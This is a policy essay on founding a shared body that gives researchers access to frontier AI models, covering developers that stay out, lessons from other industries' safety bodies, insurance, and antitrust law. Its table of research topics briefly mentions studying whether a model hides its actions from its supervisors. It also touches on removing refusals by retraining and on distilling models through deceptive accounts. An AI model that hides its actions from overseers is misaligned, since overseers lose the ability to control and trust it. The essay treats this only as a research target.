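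Small developers also cannot easily judge what joining the existing body, the Frontier Model Forum, would cost, because its annual report gives revenue but no dues formula. The founders of an access body could publish their dues formula from the start. They could also ask several small and open-weight developers to estimate how much staff time the draft specification would require, while it is still easy to change.

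## Dealing with developers that stay out

Some developers will decline to join however fairly the members split the costs. In late 2026, the most likely to do so are SpaceXAI, most start-ups, and the developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. They would stay out for different reasons, so a measure that gets one to join may not work on another.

### Who would stay out, and why

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither does any start-up, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If SpaceXAI also stayed out of an access scheme, it could still read every paper the scheme produced, copy any fix that worked for its rivals, and benefit from any increase in public trust in AI companies. It would save its dues, which were $7.5 million for the fourth large firm in the access example, and the engineering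 work of setting up research accounts. No paper based on the scheme's access would compare its safeguards with its rivals'.

A company that suspects its own safeguards are weak gains most from staying out, so its model may be the one researchers most need to examine. No public evidence shows that SpaceXAI has such suspicions. Gan lists the company among the signatories of the White House accord on audits, so it accepts some outside scrutiny.

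A start-up that stays out would get the same papers for free, including testing methods it could not afford to develop. It would also avoid the staff time membership takes and the risk that one bad finding scares off the investors it needs for its next year of work. But many start-ups are not deliberately free-riding. The Forum's entry criteria exclude firms without the resources for frontier models, and Just Security notes that start-ups have fewer resources for the legal reviews that cooperation between competitors requires.

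Open-weight developers gain less from the research. Some of the best protections for a closed model are filters that the company runs around it, which don't protect a model that people run on their own computers. A user can also cheaply retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. These developers avoid paying dues by staying out, but they can still face embarrassing findings, because anyone can download and test their models.

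The American members might not want Chinese developers in the scheme anyway. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed in 2026 that Chinese labs had used deceptive accounts to distil their models, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to make its Kimi K3 model. A research account with a high rate limit and full reasoning text would be ideal for distillation, so members would probably not let an accused lab help decide who gets one. Researchers still need to study the Chinese models, because foreign models now match American ones within four to six months, according to testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole.

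### What members can keep for themselves

Under the joining rule, an outsider joins only if it values the members-only benefits at more than the net cost of its dues. The easiest of these for a scheme to offer are early notice of flaws and a say in research priorities.

Competitors can keep each other's findings secret for a short time. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which rival security companies exchange data about attacks, often send each other reports 24 to 72 hours before publishing them. Jenkins, its chief analytic officer, writes in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that members have shared more than 215 reports this way since May 2018 and trust each other not to publish first. AI developers would want longer notice, since repairing a model's safeguards can take weeks.

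The access body should not withhold dangerous flaws from developers that stay out. If a university team finds a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of all the members' models, and the method probably works on other models too, the body should simultaneously warn every developer that is probably affected.

The duty to warn all developers about dangerous flaws makes membership less attractive. Suppose, using invented figures, that early notice of a flaw is worth $100,000 to a large developer, and that the scheme finds 90 flaws a year that may affect its model. Early notice would be worth $9 million a year, enough to justify dues of $7.5 million. If 30 of the 90 were so dangerous that the body had to warn everyone, the notice that only members get would be worth $6 million, and the developer would stay out. But a body set up to make AI safer can't sensibly attract members by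 withholding those warnings.

The access body can deny influence to developers that stay out without endangering anyone. Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit that looks for vulnerable and infected computers on the internet, gives its data away but lets paying partners vote on its work. Partners get between one and ten votes, depending on their tier, on matters such as which exposed services it scans for and which threats it "sinkholes", which means redirecting traffic from infected machines to a server that defenders control. An access body could similarly publish its findings for everyone and let members vote on research topics. Members should not vote on individual projects, because they could block the studies they fear most. Few companies would pay $7.5 million for votes alone, but votes might persuade a firm that was close to joining.

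The body will also hold some material that it cannot publish, such as a test set that would teach an attacker what to ask. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share such tools privately because publishing them could cause harm. Since the body must restrict this material anyway, it could reasonably ask recipients to open their own models to researchers in return. However, any rule that excludes non-members carries some antitrust risk, so the body will need a safety reason for each one.

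### A minimum contribution

The Cyber Threat Alliance goes further and makes its members contribute before they can receive. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started it informally in 2014 and made it a formal organisation in 2017. Its president, Michael Daniel, described the scoring in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day by submitting observables, the technical traces of an attack, such as a malicious file or the internet address it came from. An observable that was new to the system earned five points, and each piece of context, such as who was behind the attack or which industry it targeted, earned ten.

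A member that submitted only new addresses would therefore need 2,000 a day. If it attached three pieces of context to each, every submission would earn 35 points and it would need only 286 a day. The formula rewards companies for explaining what they have found, which takes more work than forwarding a list.

*Threat Intelligence Sharing in Practice* (Jenkins, 2022) reports that only members above the threshold can see the shared data. The Alliance also bans anonymous submissions, so members can see who supplied what. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's equivalent, is less strict. Its *Operating Rules* let members choose whether to submit anything, and its alerts name a source only if the source agrees.

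The stricter rule does not seem to have deterred companies. The Alliance had 12 members in 2017 and 32 by February 2021, when Daniel described it to Congress (*Homeland Cybersecurity*, 2021). Members shared nearly 300 million observables in about five years. These figures come from the Alliance's own officers and don't show how many companies would have joined without the rule.

A score also cannot measure what a member holds back. Jenkins says no member shares everything, and the Alliance does not expect them to. Some members submit only what they have seen at several customers, and some customers forbid them to pass on samples from their networks. The settings also need regular adjustment, because a rule that suited members three years ago may not suit them today.

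An access scheme should copy the principle but not the points system. Security companies collect millions of small pieces of attack data in their normal work, and a computer can count them. A developer might report only a few dozen flaws a year, and some would matter much more than others. If the scheme awarded points for each flaw, members would send in trivial jailbreaks, and a developer with strong safeguards would struggle to reach its quota.

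The scheme could instead share non-urgent flaw reports based on the access developers provide, regardless of the dues they pay. A developer whose models met the minimum specification in one quarter would receive the reports in the next. A start-up could then qualify without paying anything, and a large firm would still have to open its models to researchers. The rule would not restrict published papers or urgent warnings, so it would affect only who sees non-urgent findings in the weeks before publication.

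Members also need to believe they can share and still compete. Daniel (2025), in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, argues that companies will not make the effort to share for altruistic reasons, and that a security firm's advantage comes mostly from analysing data and acting on it, not from having the raw data. AI developers could similarly compete on how quickly they repair flaws, though this is harder to accept for a company that markets its model as having fewer flaws to begin with.

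### Studying outsiders without their consent

The access body doesn't need open-weight developers to join. It can download their models, run them on rented computers and give them the same tests as members' models. The scheme's comparisons would then include an open-weight developer even if it objected, and researchers would get the full range of models they want to compare. The members would have to pay for the computing.

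If the body studies the freely available models of developers that stay out, it could look like closed developers are paying to discredit their free competitors. To address that suspicion, the body should run identical tests on members' and outsiders' models, publish the results together and send each developer its own results in advance. Studying outsiders' models would still fill only the gap in the research, not the one in the budget, because a developer that expects the body to study its model for free has less reason to join.

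When researchers find a dangerous flaw in a closed model, they can delay publication until the company repairs it. An open-weight developer can release a repaired version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Delay therefore protects the public less when the model is open-weight, and the body may have to leave the details out of the paper permanently.

Developers that stay out and keep their models closed are harder to study. The body could buy an ordinary account and ask the model ordinary questions, but a company's terms may forbid attacks on its safeguards, and a developer that stayed out would not have promised to leave testers alone. The body can still publish a yearly list of the access each developer provided, including those that provided none. Journalists and customers could then ask a company why its rivals let researchers in and it did not.

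### When customers ask for membership

Customers could make staying out expensive by buying only from members. Suppose a government department that spends $50 million a year on AI services did this. At a profit margin of 20%, the contract would earn the winner $10 million a year, more than the $7.5 million in dues that kept the fourth firm in the access example from joining. Banks, hospitals and insurers could set the same condition. This would work without the access body withholding any findings.

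But once membership wins contracts, careless firms have a reason to join just to get them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied case. American chemical companies set it up in 1989 after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The trade association required members to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for cutting pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. The association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled anyone for falling short.

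King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that US law requires. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the normal level for a plant of its size and type.

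The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, and they polluted more than similar firms. After joining, they improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox were cautious about this difference because it was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test compares each firm with itself over time, so its estimate depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Neither test showed that membership helped.

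Pollution fell faster across the industry after 1990, but members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and customers to the firms outside it. If so, publishing a list of AI developers that refuse researchers access might change those developers' behaviour even if none of them joined the pool.

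Later studies mostly agree about pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. One of their methods relied on a firm's other plants. They give an example in a working version of the study: local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, so its Louisiana plant would enter the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside, equivalent to about four years of the average plant's progress. The working version, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average and increases of 7–9% in some analyses. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the programme does not appear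 to have made members cleaner.

Membership may have made plants safer. Members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants over the same years, by 0.66 to 2.99 a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Members of an access scheme might likewise fix the flaws that annoy their customers and neglect those that mainly endanger other people.

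The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme tried to fix this problem with outside inspectors, making third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Perhaps the certifiers were checking management practices, which a firm can adopt without polluting less. An access body should therefore check what researchers received, such as the age of the model and the number of queries, rather than whether a member has an access policy.

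Firms may also have had better reasons to take part than the badge. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on the chemical industry to test whether firms took part to get something only members got or to keep alive a programme that helped the whole industry. The data fitted the second reason better. In the access example, A, B and C pay for much the same reason, since the scheme would stop if any one of them left.

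Joining only for the reputation would also be riskier for a developer in an access scheme than it was for a chemical firm in Responsible Care. A polluting firm could join and keep assessing its own performance, whereas a careless AI developer would have to let in researchers who publish what they find. The scheme should welcome careless developers, because their models are among those most worth studying. The danger is that a developer joins, offers an old model with its filters on, and then advertises its openness. The body should be able to suspend such a member, and should let members say only which models they opened and when.

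### Why every nuclear operator joined

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO currently has 22 such members.

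INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect its members' plants. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that these reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, 2026). Utilities put up with them partly because of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all nuclear plants share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, says this made the plants each other's insurers and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

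King and Lenox point to other differences from the chemical industry. INPO had fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them. It was also backed by a regulator with the power to act. INPO twice sent its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

AI has some of these conditions. There are only a few frontier developers, and a disaster at one would hurt the others. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use nuclear power and aviation as evidence that voluntary safety bodies can play an important part in governing frontier AI. But four conditions that held INPO together are missing:

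- **Shared liability.** No law makes OpenAI pay for an accident caused by a Google model, so neither has a financial reason to inspect the other.
- **A licence to lose.** An American company does not need a licence to release a model. The US government did place export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026, according to Just Security, but it has no routine power to shut down a developer that fails an inspection.
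- **Weak competition.** A utility that helps another run its reactor safely loses few customers by it. AI developers sell to the same customers and hire from the same small group of engineers.
- **Fixed plants.** A reactor has to obey the law of the country it stands in, but anyone in the world can download an open-weight model.

Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs, only Natura Resources takes part in INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the newcomers have a different safety culture from the established operators. They do not yet run commercial plants, so insurance and licensing may still bring them in later. AI start-ups face no comparable insurance or licensing stage, so the access body would have to attract them while they are small.

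### Putting an insurer at the centre

Insurance could supply the shared liability that AI developers lack. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that governments require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The proposal bars "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because no outsider would check the risk.

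An insurer can charge careless firms more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. A single insurer that covers several firms also has a reason to fund research that helps everybody. In the access example, each dollar of research is worth 40 cents to each of the four large firms. If all of that value came from fewer insured losses, an insurer covering the four would save $1.60 for each dollar it spent, so it would fund the research without any firm having to volunteer. It would still gain if more than five-eighths of the value came from fewer insured losses, but it gets nothing from other benefits, such as better products and easier dealings with regulators.

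This is the most complete answer to free-riding among the firms it covers, because none of them could refuse the inspections and stay insured. But the conditions it depends on do not exist yet. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form on its own, so governments would have to impose the requirement. Insured companies may also take more risks because somebody else will pay for the losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's checks outweigh that effect, and critics have documented insurers that underpriced their policies to win business or made only superficial checks. Insurance against AI catastrophes is especially hard to price because there are few past losses to go on. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

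Insurance would also be a poor substitute for researcher access. An insurer would want to know about dangers that could lead to enormous claims, but it would have little interest in whether a model gives worse medical advice in Yoruba than in English. It might also keep its findings confidential, while university researchers need to publish. Insurance could still support researcher access if insurers made membership of the access body a condition of cover, as INPO membership in effect became for nuclear plants. Lawmakers willing to make insurance compulsory could also directly require developers to admit researchers. This would cover every developer within their jurisdiction, but not a lab that releases its models from abroad.

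## Keeping the scheme within competition law

A pooled scheme is an agreement among competitors, and competition law restricts such agreements most. Most of what an access body would do is probably lawful in the United States. But rivals who meet to agree on how to treat researchers could also agree to launch later, reveal less or shut out a newcomer. A start-up that could not join, a researcher the body turned away or the members' customers could then sue them.

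### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so US courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without considering any benefits. Price fixing is the standard example, and companies that fix prices cannot defend themselves by showing that the prices were fair. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that an agreement to pause AI development could easily count as a restriction on output, another typical target of the Act. The Justice Department can prosecute per se illegal agreements as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

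Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Suppose a start-up sues because an access body refused to admit it. The case would go through three steps:

1. The start-up must show that the refusal harms competition in some market, and not just the start-up. It usually has to prove that the members together have enough power to raise prices or lower quality.
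2. If it succeeds, the members must show that the rule has some benefit for competition. They might argue that admitting a firm with poor security would expose everyone's models and make the others leave.
3. The start-up can still win by showing that a milder rule would bring the same benefit, such as admitting it without letting it handle other members' material.

Michael Carrier, a law professor, found that in 97% of the rule-of-reason cases courts decided between 1999 and 2009, the plaintiff lost at the first step by failing to show harm to competition.

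Safety alone is a weak defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

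An access body should therefore defend itself in terms of competition. If researchers run the same tests on four companies' models and publish the results, buyers can choose the safest model, and developers have a reason to compete on safety. Shared vetting also lowers the cost of research. Founders should include the competition argument in what they write about the scheme, and not only say that it "protects the public", because the competition argument is the most likely to persuade a judge.

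### What an access body could lawfully do

The legal risk depends on what the members agree to do together.

| Function | Likely treatment | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Joint funding | Rule of reason, low risk | Members stay free to fund other research, and an outside accountant handles the figures behind their dues |
| Common vetting | Rule of reason, low risk | Only approvals bind members |
| Common refusal list | Probably rule of reason, but a court might condemn it quickly | The body reports facts about fraud or theft, and each developer decides alone |
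| Uniform access terms | Rule of reason if they set a minimum, high risk if they set a maximum | The charter lets every member offer more |
| Exchange of unreleased-model details | Rule of reason, serious risk if rivals learn about launch plans | Details go only to the body's staff |
| Agreed release delays | Possibly illegal per se | The body sets the length of testing and never the launch date |
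| Exclusion of rivals | Rule of reason, riskier if members control something rivals need | Published entry criteria, written reasons and an appeal |

Dues for joint funding can reveal members' confidential information. If each member pays 1% of its AI revenue, anyone who sees the bills can work out that revenue. Broad revenue bands, like those used by SEMI, the chip suppliers' association, would disclose much less. Asking each large firm for the most it would pay raises the same problem, so the firms should send their answers to a neutral adviser and never to each other.

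A shared refusal list is riskier. In the 1980s the Supreme Court considered an agreement among Indiana dentists not to send X-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers would misread the X-rays and harm patients. The Court upheld a finding that the agreement was illegal, without demanding a detailed study of the market. AI developers that jointly withheld material from people who check their products would be in a similar position.

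The body can still protect its members from a researcher who uses an account to copy a model. It could send each member a short factual report, such as "this account sent two million automated queries in a week, against the terms of the study". Each developer would then decide separately whether to close the researcher's other accounts, so even if they all made the same decision, they would not have agreed on it.

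Testing unreleased models could let rivals learn about each other's plans. If Member A finds out that Member B will have a stronger coding model ready for testing in March, it can speed up its own launch or slow down. The access body therefore has to keep even its booking calendar private. When researchers find a flaw in an unreleased model that probably affects others, the body's staff can describe the attack without naming the model. A shared body has this advantage over direct exchanges, in which the companies' own engineers handle each other's systems.

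Requiring testing before release can also unintentionally create an agreement to delay launches. If every member must give testers twenty business days with the finished model before launch, every launch may slip by about four weeks. Each company keeps control of its launch date if testers can start on an early version and repeat the main tests on the final one.

Refusing to admit a developer becomes harder to defend as membership becomes more valuable. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered an office-supply cooperative that had expelled a retailer. It held that expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something its rivals need to compete. A new access body has neither. But if hospitals and government departments start to buy only from members, a developer may need membership to compete for those customers.

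### Carmakers and clean exhaust

Two groups of carmakers have faced competition cases over joint work on pollution, which is close to what AI developers would be doing. In the first, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. The companies had researched exhaust pollution together since the 1950s and shared patents on control devices for free. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices or fitting them to cars.

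According to the department, the companies had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After California approved devices made by independent manufacturers, the carmakers found that they could fit their own to 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The decree barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about those controls. It also limited the joint statements they could make to regulators about emissions.

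Joint research made the alleged delay easier, because a company that knows its rivals' progress need not worry that one of them will get ahead. AI developers could end up delaying access in the same way. If all the members told Congress in a joint letter that giving outsiders fine-tuning access was impossible before 2029, nobody would be left to contradict them. Members should make such claims separately, and the access body should not make them at all.

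In the second case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had reported the others. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies' engineers met to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a fluid that converts nitrogen oxides into harmless gases. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can clean more exhaust before it needs a refill. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and assured each other that they would not clean exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do better.

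The Commission had never before treated a limit on technical development as a cartel when there was no price fixing or dividing up of customers. It also told the companies that they could agree on a common shape for the filler neck, quality standards for the fluid and software for dosing it.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen over an agreement with Daimler on the size of tanks for AdBlue, an emissions-cleaning fluid, but it had no objection to the carmakers standardising the tanks' filler neck. An access body's minimum specification is like the filler neck standard as long as members compete to offer more. It would become like the tank size agreement if they privately agreed to offer nothing beyond the minimum. Members would be tempted to do so, since a developer that gives researchers deeper access makes its rivals look secretive. The charter should therefore say that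 members may exceed every minimum, and the body should publish which ones do.

### GARM, the advertisers' alliance

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) shows that a lawsuit can lead a small shared body to close before any court has decided whether it broke the law. The World Federation of Advertisers launched GARM in 2019 to develop common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful online content. X, formerly Twitter, sued in August 2024, alleging that advertisers working through GARM had collectively withheld billions of dollars in spending because they disagreed with X's content policies. The federation closed GARM the same month, saying that the allegations had drained its resources.

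In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case against the advertisers because X had not shown that it suffered the kind of harm federal antitrust law recognises, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). The ruling came nineteen months after GARM closed. In July the federation and X announced a settlement, and the federation promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar.

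X has appealed against the dismissal of its suit, and in August the Justice Department sided with it against ten advertisers, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have told the Fifth Circuit, which will decide the appeal, that the judge was right. They say X lost customers to competitors after Elon Musk bought it, as reported in Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

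GARM is an imperfect comparison, because advertisers were X's customers, while an access body's members would mostly be each other's competitors. But the case matters to AI developers because the Justice Department's brief is the clearest sign that the department is willing to treat a shared standard with a public-spirited purpose as a possible boycott. It also matters because Musk runs SpaceXAI, the large American developer most likely to stay out of a pooled scheme. If the members urged customers to avoid developers outside the scheme, they could expect him to sue, as X did over GARM.

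An access body should therefore set aside money for legal defence before it opens. Saving $1 million a year from the $30 million budget in the access example would give it $3 million after three years. That would not cover a long case, so members should also agree in advance who pays the rest.

### Notification, review letters and guidance

Founders can reduce the legal risk in several ways, none of which removes it completely.

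| Legal cover | What it offers | What it leaves exposed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | A guarantee of the rule of reason, and single damages instead of triple | Government lawsuits, output limits and perhaps the duty to open existing models | Now |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present view of a specific plan | Private and state lawsuits, and a later change of mind | Now, but often takes months |
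| Agency guidance | A general account of which safety work the agencies consider lawful | Private and state lawsuits | Not yet issued for AI |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | A complete defence for joint work on certain security risks | Research on anything else | A bill, not a law |

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that sign a written agreement for joint research have 90 days to tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who they are and what they plan to do. The government then publishes a short notice. If somebody later sues over the disclosed activity, the court must use the rule of reason. A winning plaintiff recovers only its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. The court can also order a losing plaintiff to pay the members' legal fees if the claim was frivolous.

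SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, filed such a notice in the 1980s. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks and whose members include rival technology companies, has also filed one. Felstead argues that a well-drafted AI safety collaboration could qualify too, because the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

The Act suits a formal access body much better than occasional talks between engineers. If an engineer finds a dangerous jailbreak and wants to call a counterpart at another company that afternoon, they have no written agreement to notify. Just Security makes this point about AI security work in general, and adds that a review letter would also come too late. An access body has a charter, a list of members and a stable set of activities, all of which one filing can describe. The members need to update it only when a member joins or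 leaves. Founders will spend months negotiating anyway, so they can also wait for a review letter.

The Act does not fit the scheme perfectly. Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect agreed delays. It also excludes agreements that require members to supply products the joint venture did not develop. A minimum specification does roughly that, because it obliges each member to open models it built alone. The members could argue that they are lending the models to the research venture, not distributing them as products, but no court appears to have settled the question. Notification would most clearly protect the shared vetting, the grants and the testing that the body runs itself. Requiring members to keep up their own research programmes could also fall outside the Act, so it would be safer to ask them only to report what they spend.

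A business review letter could deal with that uncertainty. The companies describe their plan to the Justice Department, which states publicly whether it currently intends to sue. In 2014 it sent a favourable letter to CyberPoint, a company that wanted to run a platform for businesses to share information about cyberattacks. Members of an access body could use the same process to learn whether its specification and entry criteria raise concerns while they can still change them.

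A letter is weaker than a law because it does not bind private plaintiffs, state governments or the department's future leaders. In 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. The division's next leader might read the same charter differently.

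General guidance has not yet filled the gap. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Felstead reports that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Just Security reports that RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and others urged them to address AI. The agencies had still issued nothing on AI security when Just Security published its case for the July bill. In mid-November some of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey were still asking for guidance or quick review letters.

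Restoring the old text would be of limited help, because its main "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The four largest AI developers would almost certainly exceed that share, so an access body would need guidance written for its own situation.

### What the 2026 bill would cover

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, and two representatives did the same in the House. The Senate bill would allow companies to exchange information or "assistance" about certain AI security risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so it could plausibly cover model access for researchers. The bill would also allow companies to agree on delays or other limits to AI if they notified the Justice Department beforehand, though they would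 not have to wait for approval.

The protection applies to six risks: theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of human control over AI; AI that improves itself in ways that create one of those dangers; and unauthorised access that either creates one of them or benefits one of the four countries. Much of what researchers want to study falls outside this list.

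| Study | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes |
| Whether a model hides its actions from the people supervising it | Yes, if it substantially reduces their control |
| Whether a Chinese lab has copied an American model | Yes, if it threatens national security |
| Whether harmful requests spread over a long conversation get past safeguards | Only if the requests concern a covered risk |
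| Whether a model gives worse medical advice in Yoruba than in English | No |
| Whether a model encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm | No |
| Whether a model rejects job applicants because of their race | No |
| Whether a model reveals private information from its training data | Generally no |

The bill would not make the last four studies illegal. They would still be judged under the rule of reason, as they are now. But the bill protects only work done for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part done for other reasons. If an access body spent 40% of its budget on weapons and cyberattacks and 60% on everything else, a single agreement covering both would probably not qualify. The members could sign a separate agreement for the security research, with its own budget and records. Their lawyers might also advise them to drop the unprotected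 topics, which would leave researchers without support for studies of harm to ordinary users. Founders should set the share of the budget for those studies in the charter, before members are tempted to drop them to gain the protection.

The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Companies that receive information would also need internal controls to stop their staff from using it for anything else. Even if the companies met these conditions, the Attorney General could go to court to stop them by showing that their plan would probably increase the risks overall.

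The bill's part on information sharing excludes boycotts, so it would not protect a refusal list that members ran through such sharing. But the exclusion does not mention the separate part on agreed limits, which covers limits on the "use" of AI. If members had notified the Justice Department, they might argue that jointly refusing accounts to a lab linked to the Chinese government is such a limit, and a court would have to decide. They could not make the same argument about refusing an academic critic.

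The bill's chances are unclear. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one point in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt the most powerful companies in history (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Founders should therefore design an access body that would be lawful without the bill.

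### EU and UK rules

An access body based in the United States would still have to follow European law if it affected European markets. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The article allows an agreement whose benefits reach consumers if the restrictions are necessary and leave enough competition.

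The EU automatically exempts many joint research agreements, reasoning that cooperation helps most when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Rival developers fit this description, since each can contribute a model that nobody else has. But the exemption applies to competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%. The large developers would probably exceed that, so they would have to assess their agreement themselves and be ready to defend it.

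The UK's Competition Act has similar rules and the same 25% limit for research agreements among competitors. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the act, made cooperation on environmental agreements easier without a new law. It published guidance, promised not to act against companies that clearly follow it, and invited them to discuss their draft agreements. If it made the same offer for AI safety, an access body could check its charter with the regulator before signing.

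### Does antitrust law explain the lack of cooperation?

Developers often blame antitrust law for how little they cooperate, and their best evidence concerns distillation, in which a lab copies a model by querying it. The lab may spread its queries over hundreds of accounts at several American companies, so that no company sees the whole operation. The companies could detect it sooner by pooling what they know. Just Security lists the information that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considers useful to share, including the accounts' network addresses, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

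Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that employees at leading developers often say privately that their own lawyers' caution is a central reason for the lack of cooperation.

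This claim has some historical support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies announced that antitrust law was not an obstacle to legitimate sharing, but Congress still passed an explicit exemption twenty months later. Just Security argues that the exemption did little to change the law's boundaries but made them much clearer. Felstead suggests that similar fears may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in their 2025 exchange, though neither company has given that reason.

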